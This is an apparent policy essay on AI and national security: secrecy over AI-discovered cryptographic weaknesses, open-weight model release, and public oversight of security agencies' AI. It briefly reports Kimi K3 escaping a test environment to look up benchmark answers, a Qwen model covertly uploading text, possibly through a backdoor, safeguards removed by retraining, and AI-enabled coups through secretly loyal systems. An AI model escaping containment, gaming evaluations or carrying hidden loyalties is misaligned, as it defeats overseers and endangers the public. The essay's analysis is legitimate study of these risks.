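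The doctrine would suit AI badly because nuclear weapon design is a narrow subject with few civilian uses, while a law covering "all data" on the design of frontier models would take in much of computer science. Researchers could not know in advance whether their work would lead to an illegal idea. The existing law may still apply to AI in one narrow way. If a model produced a new nuclear bomb design, the design would presumably be Restricted Data at once, even if no official had seen it.

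### The NSA and the cryptographers

Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all the serious work on codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear. The NSA tried to regain control of the subject and sought a say over which cryptography projects the National Science Foundation funded. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that speakers at a coming conference might break arms export law. Hellman presented his students' papers himself, because a tenured professor could better survive a prosecution. The next year the government put a secrecy order on an invention by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but soon lifted it after protests.

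The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publishing them. Authors could ignore its advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Many researchers took part for a few years, and the NSA objected to very few papers, but the scheme faded as the field grew.

Meanwhile the Reagan administration worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology through universities. The National Academy of Sciences appointed a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, which heard classified briefings and reported in 1982. It concluded that open science accounted for only a small part of the loss. It would have restricted unclassified research only in a few areas that met four conditions:

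- The field was moving quickly from basic science to application.
- The research had direct military uses.
- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit soon.
- The United States was the only source, or other countries that had the knowledge protected it equally well.

Codebreaking by AI could easily meet the first three. The last is doubtful, since nobody outside China knows how close Chinese laboratories are.

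President Reagan turned much of this into policy in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If national security requires control of such research, the government must classify it. Otherwise the research should stay unrestricted, except where a statute imposes restrictions. The directive was meant to spare universities a vague middle category of "sensitive" work, in which researchers could not tell what they were allowed to say.

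NSDD-189 is still in force, but it concerns federally funded research and distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary work. Companies now conduct much of the most important AI research at their own expense, so the directive protects a professor with a federal grant far more than a researcher at Anthropic.

The last big dispute of that era was about computer code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech, and in 1999 two of three appeals judges agreed that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained it. The full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the case ended unresolved. So in both fields the government retreated before a higher court could decide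 how far its power went.

### From published attacks to withheld ones

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A large quantum computer, which exploits the physics of very small particles, could solve some of them. No such machine exists yet, but governments and companies have begun moving to "post-quantum" methods, which depend on different problems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the American standards.

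In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that Mythos Preview had found on HAWK, a candidate post-quantum standard for digital signatures. *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the company first consulted outside academics, coordinated with HAWK's developers and shared advance copies with government and industry. On one measure, the attack cut the work of recovering a key from about 2¹⁵⁰ steps to at most 2¹⁰⁸, a factor of more than four trillion, though 2¹⁰⁸ steps is still an enormous amount of work. Publication exposed hardly anyone, since HAWK was not yet a standard, and it helped NIST avoid a bad choice. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world was still choosing replacement algorithms.

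Anthropic's next publication went less smoothly. On 30 November it released four papers on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie the main post-quantum standards. The most prominent result was a quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind two of those standards. The attack beats older methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Anthropic had shown drafts to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers, and rumours spread while they studied them. According to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title on 29 November. By the next morning somebody had reversed it, which was possible because a title, unlike a long document, is short enough to guess.

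More than 20 cryptographers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group that weekend to assess the papers, and they found no short-term danger. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, notes that the group existed to give calm advice, but news of it fed the speculation. One critic called the secrecy shameful and blamed it for "unnecessary panic". That criticism looks fair for these papers, but it is easier to make once experts have checked them. The critics who concluded that nothing else was going on were wrong.

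### The pause request and the December statements

In a joint statement published by the NSA on 2 December, the agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber director disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate, more urgent announcement that day, the NSA called on operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. It also listed encryption methods to remove, though Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the guidance did not describe any of them as broken.

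The difference probably has a lot to do with the audience. A shopper's card number needs protection for a few years, while a secret agent's name may need it for decades. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. But many people saw both announcements and couldn't tell whether officials were being calm for the public's benefit or urgent for the military's.

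Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms now in use, and was separate from the lattice papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse had learned of the discovery through classified channels, declined to name the algorithms, and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

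The same day, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026) adds that the agency had made the request weeks earlier and wanted to confine any further work to a small team in close touch with it. The *Times* relied on people familiar with the matter, and neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the account. VandeHei also reported a request to pause but was unsure whether every lab had complied. He wrote that three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, had told officials of unexpectedly fast progress. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Private conversations had gone on since the summer.

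Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They also said they had reported the weaknesses promptly to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, restricted access to the findings, and promised to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

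The statement does not mention a pause. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) says the statement appears to confirm that the companies are still running encryption tests. Even if they are, they may not have refused the NSA's request, because the reported request allowed a small team to continue.

### Withholding a result or stopping the research

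The companies' statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes being careful about disclosing a discovery from slowing down discovery itself. Goldwasser supports holding back details while defenders prepare. But cryptographers trust a code only after many people have tried and failed to break it, so with less research they would know less about which codes to trust. Goldwasser also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain mathematical discoveries, and therefore that a pause would stop adversaries from making them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses, but cryptographers with no such interest have long made the same case for open testing.

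The December warnings support the argument. Officials could tell network operators to hurry only because the companies had done the research. If the companies had stopped in the spring, the weaknesses would still have existed, and defenders would have had no new reason to move faster.

Goldwasser's argument is mainly about adversaries who make the discovery themselves, but adversaries could also steal it. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the laboratories' work, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises a similar worry about new codebreaking algorithms. Stealing a finished attack from a company's files may be easier than inventing one, so research can help an adversary get it sooner. This is a reason to do the research on isolated machines with few staff, which is close to what the NSA reportedly asked for. It is a weaker reason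 to stop the research, since stopping also gives up the warning it provides.

The NSA is an awkward supervisor, though, because it has an interest in breaking into foreign systems. There is no public evidence that it kept a weakness for its own use in this case, and its advice to replace the old methods quickly would make such a weakness less useful. But with a small team reporting mainly to the NSA, outsiders could not check whether the agency had kept one.

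### How long would secrecy last?

Two laboratories separately found weaknesses, but this is only limited evidence that others could as well. The laboratories have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, and they build similar models, hire from the same pool of people and have more computing power than almost anyone else. But useful work in a neighbouring field has come from tools that anyone can use. TIME (2026) reports that researchers at Oratomic improved algorithms for a quantum computer using OpenEvolve, an open-source program that works with commercial models. Robert Huang, one of the researchers, had not expected it to find anything useful.

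Some secrets in cryptography have lasted only a few years, and others much longer. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency, invented the main forms of public-key encryption in 1973 and 1974, and academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977. IBM and the NSA knew about a powerful technique called differential cryptanalysis by 1974, but outsiders did not publish it until about 1990. Capable AI models will probably make such long-lasting secrets rarer.

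The table shows why the speed of migration matters. It gives the chance that the method is still secret at three dates, assuming that an adversary has a fixed chance of finding or stealing it each month from December 2026. The monthly chances are invented. The first date is the companies' own target, the second is the end of 2030, by which Britain wants its highest-priority systems moved, and the third is the end of 2035, by which American agencies must finish.

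| Date | 1% chance of loss each month | 5% chance of loss each month |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | 93% | 70% |
| End of 2030 | 61% | 8% |
| End of 2035 | 33% | Under 1% |

Secrecy protects an organisation well if it can migrate in seven months, but much less if it needs nine years. The American government has estimated that moving its systems, excluding national security systems, will cost $7.1 billion, which means many agencies will not migrate quickly. Secrecy also tends to delay slow organisations further, because it's hard to get money for an urgent repair when nobody will describe the fault.

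Migrating to new encryption protects new messages but not those that a foreign agency has already recorded. The companies have not said whether the weaknesses allow someone to decrypt these old messages. If so, keeping the method secret would still protect them after everyone had migrated, which would be a good reason to withhold the working details for longer than defenders need for their repairs.

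### Delay, coordination and classification

If a model finds a working attack on widely used cryptography, nobody seriously proposes publishing it that day. The practical choice is between three ways of withholding it.

| Arrangement | Who learns the details first | When others learn them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term delay | The finder, and anyone the finder tells | On a set date | The date may come before the repairs |
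| Coordinated disclosure | Developers, officials and selected experts | When those involved agree | It can drift on, and outsiders may not be consulted |
| Classification | People with clearances | When the government decides | Most defenders never learn enough to check the advice |

A fixed delay before publishing a flaw works well for ordinary software. The limit is commonly 90 days, which usually gives the developer time to issue a patch. Replacing the encryption in satellites, bank terminals and industrial machinery can take years, so a 90-day limit would mostly help attackers. A limit of several years would differ little from open-ended secrecy.

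Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company's own discovery doesn't normally qualify. But a small team's results might qualify if it did the work for the NSA under contract. The arrangement that the agency reportedly requested could therefore let the government classify private research without any new law.

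The companies have in effect chosen coordinated disclosure with no end date. The joint statement mentions only the US government as a recipient of the findings, but Cloudflare, which handles a large share of internet traffic, had also been briefed, according to its chief executive in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026). Foreign banks and the maintainers of free encryption software have the same repairs to make, and it's unclear whether any of them know more than the public.

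Releasing the information in stages would probably work better. Defenders need to know at once which methods to replace and how urgently, but they don't need the attack itself. A few independent cryptographers, including some from outside the United States, could check the full result in confidence and confirm that the advice matches it. The companies and officials could then set a date to review whether the details still need protection, and explain publicly if they decide to wait longer. Researchers should also be able to tell whether a result is secret, a principle from NSDD-189 that is useful here even though the directive doesn't bind the companies.

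### Researchers on the outside

Few universities can train a frontier model, so academics study the models that companies let them use. The discoveries of 2026 came from unreleased models, so outsiders could not have used them to repeat the work. Anthropic and OpenAI are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards may well be sensible, but they would leave the testing of the world's encryption mostly to the companies and intelligence agencies unless verified cryptographers get exceptions like those Anthropic already makes for security professionals.

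The Cryptography Incident Review Group asked the laboratories to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack, and how much effort they had spent on each. Companies have little commercial reason to publish failed attacks. Yet if a powerful model attacks a code for a month without breaking it, that is some of the best evidence available that people should use the code, and sharing the result helps an attacker very little.

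Export rules could also restrict what foreign researchers do at American universities. The rules generally exempt the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, but not controlled equipment or software used in the research. If a frontier model counted as controlled technology, a professor in Boston could publish a paper but might need a licence to let a Canadian student run the experiments. In June, Lutnick's order on Fable briefly put universities in roughly this position.

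Immigration policy adds to the uncertainty. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. By August President Trump was talking of admitting 600,000 Chinese students. In September he imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which many foreign researchers use. Loss of foreign staff is also one of the main objections to nationalising the laboratories, but universities are affected sooner because they train the students. Measures this broad cover students who work on machine translation as well as those who study dangerous pathogens.

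Visa problems and sanctions have also affected conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, partly because some researchers had struggled to get American visas. In March 2026 its organisers announced that they could not review or publish work from institutions under American sanctions, and used a broad list that included major Chinese technology companies. Chinese scientific bodies called for a boycott. Within days the organisers narrowed the rule and acknowledged that it had gone further than the law required. The original rule made little sense as a security control. Everyone can read the papers at an open conference, so turning away Chinese authors would not have kept American research from China, and it might have prevented Americans from learning about some Chinese work.

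Safety research has particular reasons to be open. If one company discovers that a common safeguard fails, every other company that relies on it needs to know. Outsiders also can't judge a claim that a model is safe without seeing the test methods. Publication carries some risk, because a detailed account of how to get past a safeguard also helps people who want to misuse the model. Researchers can often reduce that risk by warning the developer first and publishing the type of failure without the exact wording that causes it.

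Governments also hold back safety results for reasons unrelated to security. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days testing AI systems in an exercise that NIST ran with Humane Intelligence, a safety group, and found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. According to unnamed people familiar with the matter, cited in The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, NIST withheld the finished report to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment. The following July, the new administration's AI Action Plan called for the same kind of testing, but the earlier results were not available to anyone who took it up.

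## Can model weights still be published for anyone to use?

A company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them. The same is true of a scientific paper, but readers of a paper still have to do the work it describes, while anyone who downloads the weights has a finished model. This makes open weights the hardest case for a government that wants to control only the dangerous parts of AI.

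A developer that publishes its weights also gives up the kind of control Anthropic had over Fable. Users can often easily train a downloaded model to stop refusing requests, as Hedlin points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), and the developer can't repair the safeguards afterwards.

### The case for free release

Outsiders can examine an open-weight model much more closely than one they can only query. In autumn 2026 Cohere Labs, an AI research firm, ran one of Alibaba's Qwen models on its own machines and found that it tried to upload a line of text to an Alibaba server in fewer than one task in 100,000. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that other security companies reproduced the finding and thought an accident in training more likely than a deliberate backdoor. They could not have checked this if the model had been available only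 on Alibaba's servers.

Open weights also protect users from losing their supplier. The hospitals that lost Fable in June could have carried on with a downloaded model. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models limit a government's power to interfere with people's access to information. Open models are cheap as well, because any company with servers can offer the same model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

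Another reason for the United States to allow publication is that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites tests in which these models were much easier to jailbreak than American ones, and several wrote less secure code for some users than for others. Without a good American alternative, a developer who wants a model to download and adapt will probably choose a Chinese one anyway.

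### The case for a limit

The Cato Institute rejects the idea that an open model is inherently riskier than an equally capable closed one. Cato is right about most abilities, but not about those that a hosted service would block, because attackers could still use them in the open model.

Hacking is already such an ability. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, so an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

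The most alarming incidents of 2026 nevertheless involved closed models, such as those that attacked Hugging Face. Leicht decided it would be dishonest to use this as an argument for openness, because the companies making closed models had just reached dangerous levels of ability first. Open models have started to misbehave in similar ways. In August, Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. If a downloaded model does something like that, its developer may never find out.

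The size of the best open models gives some protection for now. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. No ordinary home computer can run that, so an amateur would have to rent servers, whose owner could check customers and watch for abuse. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Rented computing looks like a plausible one. Controls on renting would not stop an intelligence service or a rich criminal gang that owned its own machines.

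### How far behind are open models?

On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models had taken to match closed models' earlier scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, a new American open-weight model, was 177.

Other measurements give a longer gap. Import AI (2026) reports that in July AISI put the leading open models four to seven months behind on hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on attacks with many steps. *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the questions may end up in its training data, so Raschka's 93 days could understate Kimi's lag. All these estimates leave out unreleased closed models,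 such as those that found the weaknesses in cryptography.

The gap in hacking ability between open models and the best American models can narrow quickly. In July, Moonshot's K3 scored 32.2% in a study of hacking ability, while the best American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The US government's assessment, published by NIST, relied on a single test, ExploitBench, with only 41 tasks. In the autumn, Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench. If the July scores came from the same test, as seems likely, an open model almost reached the July level of the best American models in about three months. By then, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91% and GPT-6 Astra 100%.

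Open models may be nearly as capable as closed ones in biology. In Moonshot's results on a test called BioMysteryBench, the three open models scored within three percentage points of the best closed one. The test doesn't measure help with weapons, but the results suggest that closed models' lead in hacking is a poor guide to their lead in other areas.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot found that K3.1 Pro got better at hacking during training without being deliberately trained for it. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

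Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The scores below are Moonshot's own, and most of them appear in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

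| Model | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. It also put K3.1 Pro just below DeepSeek's model instead of above it, so on this test Moonshot did not release a model better at hacking than those already available to download. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis still rated K3.1 Pro the best open model at cybersecurity on its own tests, and found that it never refused a question on safety grounds.

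Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open access helps defenders check old software that nobody else reviews. This policy is more careful than publishing everything, but it compares the open model with closed models whose providers monitor users, and it doesn't account for whether defenders have finished patching.

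Colville reports that K3.1 Pro came within three percentage points of Mythos 5 on one important benchmark. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected defenders on 9 June, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November. On that measure, the defenders had a head start of about five months, and they lost two weeks of it because of Lutnick's order.

### Does leaving out dangerous data last?

*Deep Ignorance* is still the best evidence that model weights can be published for anyone to use. In this biology experiment, models whose training data had been filtered to leave out certain knowledge resisted later training meant to put it back. A little training can undo a refusal because the model still has the underlying knowledge, but knowledge it never learned has to be taught from the beginning by someone who has the right documents.

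Hacking is different because it depends less on particular facts. A model that can analyze how a program works can often find a way to break it, and Moonshot concluded that better general coding data had made K3.1 Pro better at security too. Colville infers that filtering slows the growth of hacking skill but doesn't stop it while general coding keeps improving. Moonshot's comparison covers only the model as released, not what happens when somebody trains it on the material that was filtered out. Since 81% of the attacks already succeed, many attackers wouldn't need that extra training.

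### Washington's position

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the Biden administration not to restrict open weights yet, because it saw too little evidence that they added much danger. It wanted the government to keep monitoring them and be ready to act. A year later the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open models, partly because they could become the standard for business and research around the world. The plan left the decision to publish with the developer.

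Kimi K3 unsettled this position in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the White House preferred banning particular Chinese models to banning all of them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and many other companies signed a letter against regulating open weights, but OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly lobbying in private to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Cheap Chinese models force both companies to hold down their prices, while Microsoft and Google earn money by hosting open models. Ball, who now works for OpenAI, wrote that a world dominated by open weights could become "a dystopian hellscape", as quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

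On 4 August officials told the leading American companies that the new testing framework would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. National cyber director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that regulation would be out of date within 48 hours. The decision was a setback for Amodei, who wants compulsory reviews of both open and closed models.

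Exempting Chinese companies does little harm, because they would be unlikely to volunteer for an American review and officials can test a published model without permission. The exemption makes much less sense for American developers, whom it apparently also covers. If testers miss a flaw in a hosted model, the developer can repair it later, as Anthropic did with Fable. A published model has to be safe enough when it is released, so it needs testing beforehand more than a hosted model does.

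### Limits in one country

A ban on American open weights would do little at present. Ergo is 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an attacker who couldn't get Ergo could download Kimi, which is better. The ban would matter if an American company wanted to publish the weights of a model well ahead of Kimi, such as Mythos 5. Even then, it would delay attackers only until a foreign company published an equivalent, which current estimates suggest would take three to ten months. That is long enough to patch a lot of software, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

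Banning Chinese models inside the United States would not stop attackers from using them either, since criminals and foreign agencies would ignore the ban. It might still be sensible to keep a particular model out of power stations or military systems if there were evidence of a backdoor, but that would protect the model's buyers rather than the people its users might attack.

Limits would achieve more if China adopted them too. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. If the final rules covered published weights, they would reduce what attackers can download far more than any rule for American companies would. At a conference in November, a DeepSeek researcher said the company was considering restricting some of its models' abilities.

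### Choosing a limit for each ability

| Option | Where it fits | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | Translation, teaching, most medicine, and persuasion, which open models can already do | New abilities that could cause grave harm |
| Delayed release | Hacking, while defenders patch | Biological weapons, because defences take years |
| Release after testing | Any model well ahead of the best open one | Foreign developers who refuse to take part |
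| Leaving out hazardous abilities | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons knowledge | Hacking, which grows out of ordinary coding |
| Prohibition | A model that could help a novice start a pandemic even after filtering | Anything that foreign companies already publish |

These options work best in combination. Testing comes first because it shows which of the others are necessary for a given model. Testers would have to remove the model's refusals and train it further, as an attacker would, because its behaviour on the day of release is a poor guide to how people will use it a month later. If the model were no more dangerous than what people can already download, the developer could publish it at once.

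The Manhattan Institute proposes a voluntary version of this. The leading laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would regularly publish capable open-weight models after independent tests. The institute admits that few models may be suitable, because each has to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and of little use to rivals who want to copy the company's best work. The plan would still give American companies a reason to publish, which a testing requirement alone would not.

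A compulsory scheme would raise a free speech question that Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption code left open. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free speech protections in case they are.

Automated AI research is the hardest ability to make a publication policy for. Publishing a model that could do most of a laboratory's research would mainly help large foreign laboratories, which have the chips to use it. It could also shorten every other lead that a policy of delay depends on. Nobody knows how to remove this ability while keeping the model good at programming, so the choice would probably be between a long delay and not publishing the model at all.

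## What does security control do to public oversight?

Cohere Labs could investigate Alibaba's model because it had the weights. When a government withholds weights, test results or methods from attackers, it usually also withholds them from the academics, journalists and rival companies who might have found a mistake. This happens even if the government restricts only the most dangerous parts of AI, where mistakes matter most. Critics also worry that appeals to security can weaken ordinary regulation, that military use can lower safety standards, and that a few officials with the best models could abuse them.

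### Opaque systems in secret agencies

Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has worked as a White House national security lawyer, describes a "double black box" in a 2025 book with that title. The inner box is the AI system, whose results even its users often can't explain. The outer box is the security agency, which keeps most of its work from the public.

Suppose an agency uses a model to decide which travellers to question at an airport. An analyst who chose a traveller could tell an inspector why, but if the model chose, the analyst may know only that the traveller got a high score. A member of Congress with the right clearance can ask about the score and still not learn what caused it. The computer scientists who might be able to work that out don't have access to the agency.

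American security agencies are already assessing the safety of AI that they want to use themselves. According to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks*, General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, set up a task force to assess how commercial models can run safely on the most highly classified networks. Its technical experts come mainly from the NSA's AI Security Center. They may well know more about attacks on AI than anyone in a civilian agency, but they work for the same general as the people who want to use the models.

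Courts and legislatures can oversee secret work, though their record is mixed. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules on requests for secret surveillance, and two committees of Congress question the agencies in closed hearings. From 2006 the court, hearing only the government's side, repeatedly approved an NSA programme that collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned of it in 2013 from a leak by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, and in 2015 an ordinary appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it. Judges who hear only one side in cases about AI would also need help to question technical claims.

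Open litigation served public oversight better in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, revealing the late date of the Pentagon's memorandum and the government's concession about Claude's risk.

### Security as an argument against regulation

Security language can also affect parts of AI that no security agency controls. Law professor Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In their 2025 advice to the US government, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a global competition whose outcome would depend on policy. The same year, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters said the country needed the moratorium to avoid losing to China. It never became law, but it would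 have affected state rules on AI in hiring as well as on frontier models.

Abiri argues that giving up safety rules for speed makes sense only if three things are true. First, the extra speed must produce a lasting lead, but Abiri cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Second, the rules must slow companies down a lot, yet companies report that well-designed rules can make development smoother. Third, the lead must add more to security than the rules would have, and Abiri expects deregulation to make cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control more likely.

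The second point is the weakest because, as Abiri acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. The first point would matter less if automated AI research made a lead of a few months decisive. The company submissions don't show how much companies' statements influenced officials.

In a more recent case, the Justice Department set up an AI task force in January 2026, and a department memo told it to consult White House advisers about state AI laws that "warrant challenge". In October the department merged this group, with its staff and open matters, into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The same office now deals with state laws that the administration dislikes and coordinates cases against foreign states and criminals who misuse AI. Bracewell's *The Implications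 Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) adds that it will advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

Security arguments can support regulation as well as deregulation. Amodei uses them to call for compulsory testing and limits on the speed of AI research. The federal government also has a reasonable claim to take the lead on frontier risks, since state legislators can't read classified reports on Chinese laboratories. But those reports aren't relevant to whether an employer should use AI to reject job applicants.

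### How safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race lowers the standard of safety itself. They compare AI with nuclear power, citing Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who supported the use of the bomb against Japan. Starr thought that experts should estimate a technology's risks and society should decide how much risk to accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life, and a design target far below that. Engineers therefore had a number to work to, even during an arms race with the Soviet Union.

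There is no agreed numerical safety limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies have set their own limits instead, and that they use terms such as "safety case" more loosely than safety engineers do. In engineering, a safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, which is hard to write for a model that people might use for almost anything. Loose standards could also spread from military to civilian AI, because military safety standards influence civilian ones.

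The Pentagon's view that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment fits this account. The White House text of NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, does require testing and verification to assure "appropriate" reliability, but that clause doesn't specify how often a system may fail.

Khlaaf and Myers West give good reasons to expect accidents, but they don't trace a particular accident to a lowered standard. Much of their criticism is of companies rather than security agencies. The armed forces have decades of experience in safety engineering, and agencies that know how adversaries attack can test for weaknesses that a civilian regulator would miss. Khlaaf and Myers West want AI to meet the standards that already apply to other military systems, which would put that experience to use.

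The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has a similar objection to NSPM-11. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that NSPM-11 replaced a Biden memorandum that came with a detailed framework, which banned some uses of AI, identified "high-impact" uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. NSPM-11 has no such framework. EPIC also objects to NSPM-11's reference to the privacy and civil liberties of American "citizens", because the law also protects many noncitizens.

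The White House says that civil liberties and constitutional protections are "non-negotiable". That principle is reassuring, but it gives little help to an official deciding whether a new system needs extra scrutiny. Purchasing rules might fill part of the gap. In CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, one contributor wants agencies and companies to build "assurance and accountability infrastructure", and expects their purchases over the next three years to determine which suppliers succeed. An agency could, for example, buy only systems that keep records an inspector can read.

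### When a few people control the best models

Anyone who tries to seize power illegally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals can stop the attempt. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that AI could remove this obstacle by doing those people's work. Leaders might openly deploy AI systems that obey only them. Someone might train a secret loyalty into systems that the whole government later uses. A small group might also have sole access to AI that is highly capable at tasks such as hacking or military planning.

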